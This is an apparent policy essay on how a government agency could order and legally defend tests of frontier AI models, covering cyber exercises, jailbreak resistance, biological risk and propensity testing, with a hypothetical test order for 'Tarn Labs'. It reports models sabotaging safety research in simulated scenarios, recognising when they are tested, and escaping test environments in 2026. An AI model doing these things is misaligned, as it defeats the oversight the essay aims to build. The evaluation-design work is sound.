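These exercises are still some way from real attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and its designers built in a route to the target. AISI treats such exercises as weaker evidence than its narrower hacking tasks because there are only a few exercises, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A model may fail because it is bad at hacking or just because it loses track of a long plan.

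The more urgent problem is that these tests go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By summer, the best model completed it in seven of ten attempts. AISI built a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Its machines had endpoint protection, and its designers planned no route in. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

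Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy exercise in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The exercise can therefore distinguish the older model from the newer two, but it can't show which of the newer two is more dangerous, or how much harder a network either could break into.

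At that point, a regulator may not need a new test, even though a researcher who wants to measure progress does. If the agency only wants to know whether a model can take over a weakly defended network, it can keep using The Last Ones. The test will be most useful for cheaper models and those with open weights, which AISI has found are several months behind the leading models. For the strongest models, the agency would have to order a newer exercise.

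### Safeguards

A safeguard test is directly connected to the hazard because the tester does roughly what a criminal would do. A model can also fail it very easily. For example, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks for AISI and CAISI.

Measuring strong safeguards is harder. AISI has measured them by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable in some way. The measure is sensible, but it depends on who attacks the system, and it doesn't count narrower jailbreaks like the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

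An agency could order either of two versions of a test of how well a model resists attacks. In the first, the developer reruns a fixed collection of known attacks and reports how many succeed. Any competent team should get nearly the same result, but it covers only known attacks. In the second, outside experts attack the model for a set number of hours. This is closer to the real threat, but two teams could easily get different results.

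If the testers find a way past the safeguards, another team can confirm it by repeating the same steps and the developer can try to block it, which makes this kind of bad result more useful than most. Officials would still have to judge how serious the gap is, and they have no agreed scale for that, as the Fable 5 dispute showed.

### Biological misuse

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so testers use substitutes. The easiest is a set of written questions. Different teams can run the same questions and should get similar scores, which makes this test look more settled than it is.

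MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the models AISI had tested far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. An official should therefore expect any new frontier model to score high on tests of this knowledge, so a high score would hardly help to decide which models need restrictions. The score also doesn't measure the practical work a person would still have to do, such as keeping a cell culture alive after learning why the last one died.

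A better test would be a controlled trial. The testers would recruit people with little laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and count how many in each group completed a series of harmless laboratory tasks. The difference between the groups would measure how much the model helps. But recruiting, training and supervising the volunteers could take months, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

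Secrecy makes these methods harder to improve because outside scientists can't find faults in a test they haven't seen. But a public question set on weapons could itself be dangerous, and developers could train on it. The TRAINS Taskforce, which covers biological and chemical risks, had not disclosed its benchmarks as of May 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

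### Propensity

AISI probably has the most developed public example of a propensity test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examined how well the models could tell a test from real use. AISI later expanded the scenarios and ran them on versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release.

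The setting is a good choice, because AI companies use models this way and a model that sabotaged its work there could make later models less safe. But a model that is honest in a laboratory might not be honest when it handles customers' refunds. A model's tendencies vary with the situation far more than a skill like hacking does, so an agency would need tests that cover many scenarios.

It would also need many runs. A model that behaves well in 300 independent runs could still misbehave about once in every 100. At that rate, an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day would misbehave many times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way in the test as elsewhere, which is hard to accept given the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2.

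These tests are worth running because they sometimes catch problems, but they are the least ready of the four to be used as grounds for declaring a model safe. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that controls should rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. An agency might learn more about propensity by demanding a developer's records of what its agents have done in real use than by ordering a new test.

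### What standards exist

Frontier AI has nothing like the library of numbered OECD guidelines that EPA draws on.

In January 2026 the US government's CAISI issued a draft NIST guide to choosing and running automated benchmark tests of language models and reporting the results. The guide doesn't set pass marks or specify which tests to use for which hazards, so a developer could follow it and still choose an irrelevant benchmark.

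CAISI also uses its own method to combine many cyber benchmarks into one scale, on which a 400-point difference represents a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. The scale is useful for comparing models only if they were tested on similar benchmarks. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the scale using ExploitBench alone, and gave it a wider margin of error for that reason.

Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to the checks described here. Its safety chapter calls for valid, reproducible evaluations and elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could manage. But developers still choose the tests, and Martino Lena points out that even where the Code requires a justification, they have room to decide how much justification is enough.

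Government testing bodies from several countries also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. After a meeting of the network, AISI published a post in February 2026 titled "International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations". A common protocol from this group would help a regulator because it would carry more weight than one that a single agency devised.

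The AI Office's latest initiative is mainly about who does the testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of November 27, 2026, it invited experts to propose ways of running "embedded evaluations" and to discuss them at an online workshop in January 2027. In such an evaluation, independent outsiders work with a developer for an extended period and have access to its models, systems, staff and documents much as employees do. They could examine internal models and logs of real use, which might partly address the problem that models can recognize when they are being tested.

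Months after gaining the power to examine models, the AI Office is still working out basic questions about evaluators: what qualifications they need, who should grade them, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and how to settle a dispute if they want to widen their inquiry.

### The no-standards objection

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, says that untested auditors bring "all liability and no standards". DeepLearning.AI would welcome a standard set of benchmark tests but thinks the free market should produce them. It warns that government tests before release would slow American developers and could help large companies shut out open-source competitors.

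The complaint about liability is strong if a company can be punished for its score. A developer that lost the right to sell a model because of one propensity test could fairly object that another team might have got the opposite result. The complaint is much weaker if the company only has to run the test and report the result honestly. An agency can fine a developer for refusing to run The Last Ones even if the agency hasn't decided how many completed steps are too many.

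The argument for leaving tests to the market is partly right. ExploitBench came from a university, and Anthropic, Amazon and others are drafting a scale for jailbreaks. Regulators could adopt such work instead of inventing their own. But developers have not settled on common practices on their own. AISI notes that some organizations report the token limits they used and others don't. Without the limits, a reader can't tell whether a model scored poorly because it is weak or because the test gave it too few tokens. Even if the market designs the tests, someone may still have to make every developer run the same one.

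One reply to the objection is that an order can fix the question and leave the method open. An agency could ask whether a model can take control of a simulated network from a foothold inside it, require results at 10, 50 and 100 million tokens, and let the developer choose the prompts and tools. This works well when the model succeeds, because the choice of prompts then matters little. When the model fails, the agency has to know how hard the developer tried, so it would need at least the budgets, the transcripts and how the developer counted refusals. The approach mostly fails for propensity tests, because the choice of scenario largely determines the answer even to a clear question such as "Does this model deceive people?"

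Others reply that methods mature only when people have to use them. AISI's experience supports the idea that methods improve with use. It learned about cheating, inadequate budgets and the faulty router by running tests, and would not have done so by waiting for a finished standard. It now plans to correct Zero Energy by having models start from two positions, one outside the network and one inside. But AISI did this work with models that developers had agreed to provide, so it doesn't show that compulsion is necessary. The case for compulsion is stronger when cooperation fails. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Martino Lena, and AISI could not require it to.

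A legal duty does not guarantee good methods, as the endocrine programme showed. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and someone has to pay to build them whether or not an agency can issue orders.

An agency can reasonably order an immature test to learn from it, provided it states that purpose and attaches no penalty to the score. People may read a good result as official reassurance. If an agency publishes a good result from a propensity test, it should also publish the share of runs in which the model showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

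## Drafting an AI test order: a worked example

Suppose Congress has passed a statute modelled on section 4 of TSCA. The statute lets an agency order a developer to test a model and pay for the test if the agency needs the result for a decision. The agency must write a statement of need and start by ordering a cheap screening test.

The order below, the developer Tarn Labs and its model Tarn 4 are all hypothetical. Tarn 4 is a few months behind the strongest models, and Tarn Labs plans to publish its weights. The agency wants to know whether the model can break into computer networks. The prices, running times and release dates used in the calculations are real.

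### Need

> Tarn Labs has published one hacking score for Tarn 4. It capped each attempt at 2 million tokens, counted refusals as failures, and did not test an attack on a whole network. The agency needs a better measurement to decide whether to warn network operators and whether to oppose publication of the weights.

The draft lists specific faults in the evidence Tarn Labs has already published, as EPA did for Pigment Violet 29, and names the decisions that depend on the answer. Reusing a general paragraph about AI and hacking in every order would save the agency about a week, but Tarn Labs couldn't tell from that paragraph what was wrong with the evidence. If Tarn Labs can respond by sending a result it already has, the agency did not look hard enough before writing this clause.

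### Model version

> "Tarn 4" means the underlying model, without its safeguards against hacking, in the version that Tarn Labs offers to customers on the date of this order. Tarn Labs must keep a copy of that version for two years.

A product name does not identify the model to be tested precisely enough. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a hacking request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A developer that ran a hacking test through a service like this could report a score that partly reflected the older model's answers, and the agency might notice only that the new model seemed no better than the last one.

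The agency needs to know what Tarn 4 can do without its training to refuse harmful requests, because people who download the weights can often remove that training, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Testing with the safeguards on would show only what Tarn Labs' customers can do today.

The order also has to fix the version, because a model can improve without changing its name. The newer of the two Claude Mythos Preview versions that AISI tested was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

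### The question

> Does Tarn 4 ever take over the target without human help when it starts from one machine on a simulated office network of about 20 machines, with nobody defending the network?

It would be harder to test whether Tarn 4 can beat a defended network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests probably need active defenders now that AI agents have outgrown simpler settings. They also warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. Two developers who hired different defenders could not compare their scores.

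The draft uses the easier question because small organizations often have weak defences, and a yes would be enough to justify warning them. It would be the wrong question for one of the strongest models, because the agency would already expect a yes and the result would not change any decision.

### Method and tester

> Tarn Labs must use the network exercise and scoring software on the agency's list of methods, without changes. It may choose its own prompts and tools, which it must describe in a study plan within five days. It may start testing if the agency does not object within five more days. Tarn Labs may run the test itself or hire a laboratory. The agency may watch and will repeat 30 runs with the same model, prompts and tools.

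A fully fixed method is the fastest to administer and gives comparable scores, but the agency may choose prompts or tools that suit Tarn 4 badly. If Tarn Labs designs the whole test, it can use its knowledge of the model, but it can also make the test easy to pass. The draft therefore fixes the network and the scoring and leaves the rest to the study plan. If early runs crash or end in software errors, that would suggest the fixed part is faulty, and the agency should pause the deadline while it fixes the problem.

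To make scores comparable, the order has to specify a benchmark's tasks as well as its name. CyScenarioBench, for example, tests whether a model can carry out an attack with many dependent steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* sets out these attacks in diagrams called attack trees. Anthropic lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

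Tarn Labs could test the model soonest, since it already has the version without safeguards and knows how to get it to perform well. But it has little reason to try hard, because a high score could block the model's release. An outside laboratory has less to gain from a low score but would need time to learn the model.

The 30 repeat runs check either tester's results with little effort. Suppose Tarn Labs reports no successes in 300 runs and the agency gets two in 30. If the true success rate were 1%, the agency would see two or more successes less than 4% of the time, so it should ask what Tarn Labs did differently.

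### Elicitation budget

> Each run may use up to 100 million tokens. Tarn Labs must record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and must not tell the model its limit.

A low token limit saves money and makes it easier to compare models over time. AISI caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. In AISI's study with Irregular, models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

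The order doesn't need to require separate runs for each limit. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves from single long runs by noting when the model first succeeded. A run that first succeeds after 30 million tokens counts as a failure at a limit of 10 million and a success at 50 million. Under the draft, the model isn't told its limit, because that might change how it paces itself.

If the token limit is too low, the success rate will still be rising when the runs end. McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the full limit with the rate at half of it, and call growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That threshold is strict for this order, because in 300 runs a single success in the second half of the token limit would push growth above it.

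### Number of runs

> Tarn Labs must complete 20 independent runs. If none succeeds, it must complete 280 more.

If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence, set that chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

- For 20 runs, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.
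- For 300 runs, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) starts with a 1% rate and calculates that 299 clean trials are needed to rule it out, which is almost the same answer.

The table shows the cost at two prices per run. The lower price, $85, is roughly what AISI paid for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The higher price, $168, is the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the harder Zero Energy exercise. Bowley (2026) reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that AISI's best Opus 4.6 run took about 10 hours, so the last column assumes 10 hours per run, with 30 runs at a time.

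| Runs, all failures | Success rate still possible | Cost at $85 a run | Cost at $168 a run | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | $1,700 | $3,360 | 10 hours |
| 60 | 5% | $5,100 | $10,080 | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | $25,500 | $50,400 | About 4 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $255,000 | $504,000 | About 6 weeks |

These figures exclude staff time, which might well cost more than the tokens in the smaller tests. Even so, any company that can train a model like Tarn 4 can afford 300 runs. Ruling out a success rate ten times lower costs about ten times as much, so an agency can't rule out very rare successes this way.

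An agency that took its price from the wrong source could greatly overestimate the cost of the tests. A widely quoted estimate put one Mythos Preview run at $12,500, and at that price 300 runs would cost $3.75 million. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate priced every token as output, the text a model writes. Most of the tokens in a long run are probably text the model rereads, which is far cheaper. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens but only $0.20 per million tokens of text the model has already processed.

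Whether the extra 280 runs are worth paying for depends on what an attacker could afford. At $85 an attempt and a 14% success rate, a break-in costs an attacker about $600 on average. At 1% it costs $8,500. After 20 failures the agency can't rule out the first figure, which is low enough to worry about. (Both figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts.)

Starting with 20 runs still makes sense as a screening test. A model with a true success rate of 30% would almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 runs, and Tarn Labs could then stop. A model with a 1% rate would have no successes in 20 runs about 82% of the time, so the second stage is necessary. If the agency's decision depends on the exact rate, it should order more runs even after a success, since one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

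The calculation fails if the runs aren't independent, so each run needs a fresh copy of the network and no memory of earlier runs. Kaur also warns that a model might detect the test and follow one strategy throughout, in which case 300 runs could provide little more evidence than a few.

### Containment

> The exercise must have no connection to the internet. Tarn Labs must record all network traffic, have someone on duty who can stop the runs, and tell the agency within 24 hours if the model reaches any machine outside the exercise.

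Several models escaped from tests in summer 2026. If an agency then ordered a hacking test without this clause and another model escaped, the agency would share the blame. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low".

Cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic, because real attackers download tools and read documentation. A monitored connection would be more realistic, but the model could use it to look up answers or attack outsiders. The draft instead assumes that the exercise includes local copies of common software. If those copies are inadequate, the traffic records will show repeated failed downloads, and the agency should treat the score as too low.

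### Reporting format and confidentiality

> Tarn Labs must report whether each run succeeded, the last step completed, the tokens used, any refusals and why the run ended. It must keep full transcripts for two years and send the agency any that the agency selects. The agency will publish this order, the number of runs and the number of successes. It will not publish working attack code or the solution to the exercise.

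An average score would be shorter but could mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, according to AISI. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged only about 18. An official who saw only the average might conclude that the model usually completed most of the steps but never all of them.

The agency can't read every transcript either. In 300 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, the model could process 30 billion tokens, though much of that may be repeated text. Software would have to search the transcripts for cheating and refusals, and staff could then read the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest.

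EPA publishes its test orders and the resulting data, except for information that qualifies as confidential under TSCA. Publishing all the AI transcripts would let outsiders scrutinize the test, but it would also reveal working attacks and the test's answers. If every developer's score suddenly jumped on this exercise but not on others, the solution might have leaked. It is harder to detect when the agency is withholding too much, so the agency could let a few outside experts see the full record under a confidentiality agreement.

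Tarn Labs may also claim that its prompts and tools are trade secrets. The agency can keep them out of the published version, but it needs to see them to repeat the runs.

### Deadline

> Tarn Labs must submit its results within 30 days of this order.

The draft allows up to ten days for the study plan, and the 300 runs take about four more if Tarn Labs does 30 at once. That leaves about two weeks to repair failed runs and check the transcripts. Doing one run at a time would take 125 days, so the study plan should state how many will run at once.

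Thirty days is realistic for a method that already exists. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in the 11 days between its release on July 16, 2026 and the planned release of its weights. If the deadline is much shorter, Tarn Labs would probably request an extension or submit a report full of incomplete runs. If it is too long, Tarn Labs may publish the weights before the agency sees the result, so the agency should send the order well before the planned release.

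### Issuing the order before the next model arrives

Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed five months later, on November 9. EPA needs at least six months to prepare a test order. At that pace, if an agency had started work on a similar order the day Fable 5 came out, the order would have been ready on December 9 at the earliest, a month after Fable 5.2 came out.

The real gap was even shorter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. That was 84 days after Fable 5 and 69 days before Fable 5.2. The table compares three ways of preparing the same order, each with 30 days for the test.

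| How the agency prepares | Model tested | Order ready | Results due | Newest Fable model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At EPA's pace | Fable 5 | December 9 | January 8 | Fable 5.2 or a later one |
| With templates and a listed method | Fable 5 | July 7 | August 6 | Fable 5 |
| With an order that follows the model family | Fable 5.1 | Before release | October 1 | Fable 5.1 |

The July date assumes four weeks of preparation: one to review the developer's existing results, one to write the statement of need, and two for legal and management review. That is an estimate, since no agency has done this for an AI model.

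Templates would save some drafting. EPA has one for the response procedure and others for the technical requirements, and it merges them into each order. The cover email in EPA's second order on the flame retardant TBBPA has blanks for the chemical's name, the company's contact and the dates. An AI agency could similarly reuse its clauses on containment, reporting and confidentiality.

The list of methods would save more time, since choosing a method is one of EPA's slowest steps. The list could include the price and running time of each exercise. But the agency would have to build and check the exercises in advance, and replace them as models improve.

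Even with four weeks of preparation and a 30-day test, results take 58 days. For Fable 5.1, they would have arrived only 11 days before Fable 5.2 replaced it. An order that already covered the whole model family would have produced results 28 days sooner.

### Retest trigger

> For 18 months, this order also applies to any model that Tarn Labs trains from Tarn 4 or offers as its replacement. Tarn Labs must repeat the test for each one and report within 30 days of release. It must also repeat the test if an updated version of a model scores at least 5 percentage points higher than the tested version on the agency's listed set of short hacking tasks.

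The agency could instead issue a new order for each model and explain why each one is needed. That would be fairer to the developer but would add back the four weeks. Requiring a retest after every update would cover every change, but the developer might be testing constantly. The draft covers every new model but only those updates that appear to make a model better at hacking. The 18-month limit makes the agency reconsider whether the testing is still useful.

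The trigger must specify which test counts and how to measure the increase. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one internal test. The scores were 89.6% and 81.3%, so a trigger of "10%" would apply if it meant a relative increase, but not if it meant percentage points, because the difference was only 8.3 points. Mediasat reports that, according to an Anthropic footnote, the two models were roughly equal on the company's other evaluations of the same ability, so a developer that could choose the evaluation could usually avoid the retest.

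The short tasks are better for detecting a change than the network exercise, which gives only one pass or fail per run. Tarn Labs would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 30% and 60% on the exercise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that running each of two agents through a large set of tasks nine times is typically enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points with the same reliability.

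The retest trigger should be sensitive enough that the agency doesn't learn of a jump in ability from someone else's test, but not so sensitive that developers keep retesting and getting the same result.

### When the budget office has to approve

Like EPA's chemical orders, an AI test order would need clearance from the White House budget office if the agency made the same demand of ten or more "persons", which under the Paperwork Reduction Act include companies. The budget office's regulation, eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public*, counts everyone who receives the same demand within any 12-month period, so an agency can't avoid the threshold by sending nine orders in March and nine more in September.

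A separately incorporated subsidiary also counts if the agency should expect the recipient to pass the demand on to it. Employees don't count, and neither does a laboratory that the recipient hires to comply. The order to Tarn Labs therefore involves one person, or a few if its subsidiaries have to respond. Testing later models wouldn't add more people to the count.

So few companies build frontier models that an agency might never send the same order to ten of them. But under a second rule, the budget office presumes that a demand has reached the threshold of ten if it goes to all or a substantial majority of an industry. Suppose the agency sends one order to all five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Those five could well be a substantial majority of American frontier developers, so the agency would probably need clearance.

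Presumptions can usually be rebutted with evidence, so the agency could argue that five companies are plainly fewer than ten. It could also define the industry more broadly, to include the many smaller companies that build AI models. Relying on either argument is risky, because a company doesn't have to answer a demand that needs clearance but lacks a valid control number from the budget office. If the argument failed, all five could refuse.

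Standard templates make this problem more likely. Orders with different questions don't count together, but an agency that wants comparable results has to ask every developer the same questions.

The safest solution is to get a general clearance before issuing any orders, as EPA sought in 2020. The agency would have to publish its plans and consider public comments, but it could do this while building its list of methods. The regulation also exempts demands made during an investigation of a specific company, once the agency has opened a case file. That exemption would suit an order issued after one developer's model had escaped, but not routine tests of the whole industry.

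The budget office can also refuse clearance. Independent commissions such as the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can override a refusal, but the Commerce Department can't. Congress might consider this difference when deciding which agency should be able to order AI tests.

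## Defending the order in court and dealing with refusal

In July 2024, in *Vinyl Institute v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit threw out an EPA order to test a solvent on birds. According to Bloomberg Law, this was the first court opinion on the power to order tests that Congress gave EPA in 2016. It is the best available guide to how judges would treat an AI test order.

### The bird test

The solvent was 1,1,2-trichloroethane, which manufacturers use mainly to make plastics and other chemicals. EPA's *Order Under Section 4(a)(2) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2022) required seven companies to test whether it harms reproduction in earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would keep adding the chemical to the diet of northern bobwhite quail and see how well they bred. The companies formed a consortium managed by a trade group, the Vinyl Institute. It agreed to run both tests but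 challenged the bird test in court.

Vinyl Institute (2023) argued that EPA had not shown a data gap that only a long animal study could fill and had not explained why it rejected alternatives to animal testing. It also said EPA had not shown that birds are exposed to enough of the chemical to justify a test, or explained why it needed an order instead of a consent agreement.

EPA had answers to several of these points but had not published them. Spreadsheets in its internal files, which the companies got only after they sued, listed the studies and computer models it had considered and put the cost of the bird test at $288,283. In a statement to the court, an EPA official explained why toxicologists don't use data on mammals to predict effects on birds.

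Judge Henderson wrote for the court in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) that EPA could not defend its testing order with material it had kept private. She relied on the *Chenery* principle that a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it. EPA could still use public documents outside the order, such as its plan for evaluating the chemical.

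| Issue | What EPA had published | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Existing evidence | A discussion of one 1979 study on chicken eggs, and a table that mentioned other data without naming the studies | Inadequate |
| Use of animals | A statement that no alternative method would work | Inadequate, because EPA didn't explain why each alternative failed |
| Tiered testing | A review of existing evidence in place of a screening test | Allowed in principle, but the review was inadequate |
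| Order instead of a rule | A statement that an order would be faster | Adequate |
| Exposure of birds | Monitoring data that found the chemical in soil and water | Adequate, since EPA didn't have to prove a particular level of exposure |
| Cost and laboratories | Nothing | Inadequate |

The court accepted speed as a reason for choosing an order because "the agency is, after all, behind schedule". One of the three judges did not join that part of the opinion or the part on exposure. EPA lost even though the court agreed that it needed data on long-term harm to birds.

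An agency that issues an order can skip rulemaking, but it still has to give its reasons. EPA issued its order without a cost estimate and found out in court that it was missing. If EPA had proposed a rule instead, a company commenting on the draft would probably have pointed out the omission.

TSCA sets an unusually strict standard for reviewing test orders, and Congress could choose a more lenient one for AI. That would help an agency with weak evidence, but the agency would still have to disclose its reasons, because *Chenery* applies to agency decisions generally.

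The court refused to consider a report by the companies' scientific consultant because the companies could have sent it to EPA within 30 days of the order or asked for more time. A developer that saves its best evidence for court also risks having the judge refuse to consider it.

### What EPA did next

The court cancelled the order and sent the matter back to EPA, which apparently never reissued it. All of EPA's later test orders covered PFAS. EPA's draft *Risk Evaluation for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane*, published in July 2026, found that the solvent poses an unreasonable risk to workers but not to the environment. If EPA reached its environmental conclusion without the bird study, the industry had a point in saying that some gaps in the data don't matter.

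Inside EPA's *EPA Test Order May Mark Path Under Novel D.C. Circuit TSCA Precedent* (2024) treated an October 2024 order as an early sign of how the agency would adapt to the court's ruling. The order, reproduced in Fluorotelomer Consortium's *Petition for Review* (2024), covered 6:2 FTAc, a PFAS used to make plastics and textiles. EPA described a 28-day study in which the chemical enlarged rats' livers and kidneys, but said it could not rely on the study because it had seen only a summary. It also included the results of its cancer-prediction software and put the data it had received from the companies in a public file. EPA issued this order on TSCA's older ground, which requires a finding of possible risk, so the order doesn't show exactly what EPA would have needed for the court to uphold the bird test.

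The companies' consortium sued anyway in December 2024, according to *EPA faces suit over ‘forever chemicals’ test order* (Borst, 2024). Better reasons make an agency more likely to win but may not stop a company from suing.

### How the Tarn Labs order would fare

The hypothetical order to Tarn Labs names specific faults in the company's published score, which helps justify the order. A court that followed *Vinyl Institute* would probably still find the justification inadequate, because the agency didn't discuss anyone else's tests of Tarn 4, include a cost estimate, check whether a laboratory was available or explain why it chose an order. The agency could fix this with a short public appendix, since it already has estimates of the price and running time.

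The retest clause is harder to defend. All the agency's reasons concern Tarn 4, but the clause also covers models that don't exist yet. The agency should explain why it expects a successor to be at least as good at hacking, and let Tarn Labs submit existing evidence in place of a new test.

Secret evidence would be a bigger problem for an AI agency than for EPA. Suppose the agency suspected Tarn 4 because of a result on the NSA's classified benchmark. Under the reasoning in *Vinyl Institute*, the agency could not defend its order with a result it never disclosed. Congress could let judges read such evidence in private, as it does under IEEPA, the main sanctions law. But the agency would be safer relying on public evidence where possible. In January 2025, the Supreme Court relied only on the public record when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale, although the government had also filed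 classified evidence.

### Objections to the order itself

A developer could also argue that even a well-explained order is unlawful. No US agency has issued an AI test order, so no court has ruled on how these arguments apply to one.

| Objection | What is settled | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lacks authority | Judges interpret the statute for themselves | Whether an older, general law could cover AI tests |
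| The order compels speech | The government can require some factual disclosures | Whether every kind of test result counts as factual |
| The test is an unreasonable search | For most businesses, a demand for records must allow review before punishment | Whether running a test is a search |
| The agency is taking trade secrets | Trade secrets can be property that the Constitution protects | Whether a developer accepts disclosure by selling a model |
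| The fine needs a jury | The government needs a jury to fine someone for securities fraud | Which other fines need one |

### Authority

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency can still win without deference. The D.C. Circuit later reviewed EPA's decision to list two PFAS as hazardous under the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of polluted sites. The court interpreted the law for itself and upheld the decision, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous*.

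The Superfund ruling matters for any AI statute that lets an agency act when a model "may" be dangerous. The court read "may" as requiring only a possibility of substantial danger, but said the risk must be "serious and real, not hypothesized". It also held that some uncertainty does not prevent EPA from acting, as Kelley Drye's *PFOA and PFOS Are Upheld as CERCLA Hazardous Substances* explains. Under similar wording, an agency could probably order a hacking test because comparable models had broken into practice networks. It would have more trouble if it could point only to a scenario nobody had observed.

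A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. This argument would be strong against a testing regime built on the Defense Production Act but weak against a statute that expressly lets an agency order AI tests, especially if the order covers one model and costs about $50,000.

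### Compelled speech

The government can make companies disclose some facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require accurate information about fees in lawyers' advertising. Under that ruling, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made certain clinics tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion.

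Developers in California would probably rely on two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. One blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. The other blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments would have gone to the state and not the public. In both cases, the court objected to making companies give opinions on contested subjects.

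The order requires Tarn Labs to report a fact, the number of runs that succeeded. A court would probably uphold that demand, though *Zauderer* concerned advertising and may not apply directly to a report to the government. An order to state whether Tarn 4 is "safe" or "deceptive" would be much easier to challenge. For a propensity test, the agency should therefore ask for counts of defined actions, such as how often the model reported finishing a task it had not finished, and draw its own conclusions.

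A developer might also claim that requiring its model to produce output for the test is compelled speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Other judges may disagree, but I expect this objection to fail even if they do, because the output of a hacking test is mostly commands to a practice network.

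### Search without prior review

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they are punished for refusing. It recognized an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but frontier AI is unlikely to qualify.

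It is unclear whether a test order is a search, because the developer runs the test and sends in the results. An access order looks much more like one, since officials examine the company's property. Either way, the agency can avoid most of the problem by letting the developer go to a judge before any penalty applies.

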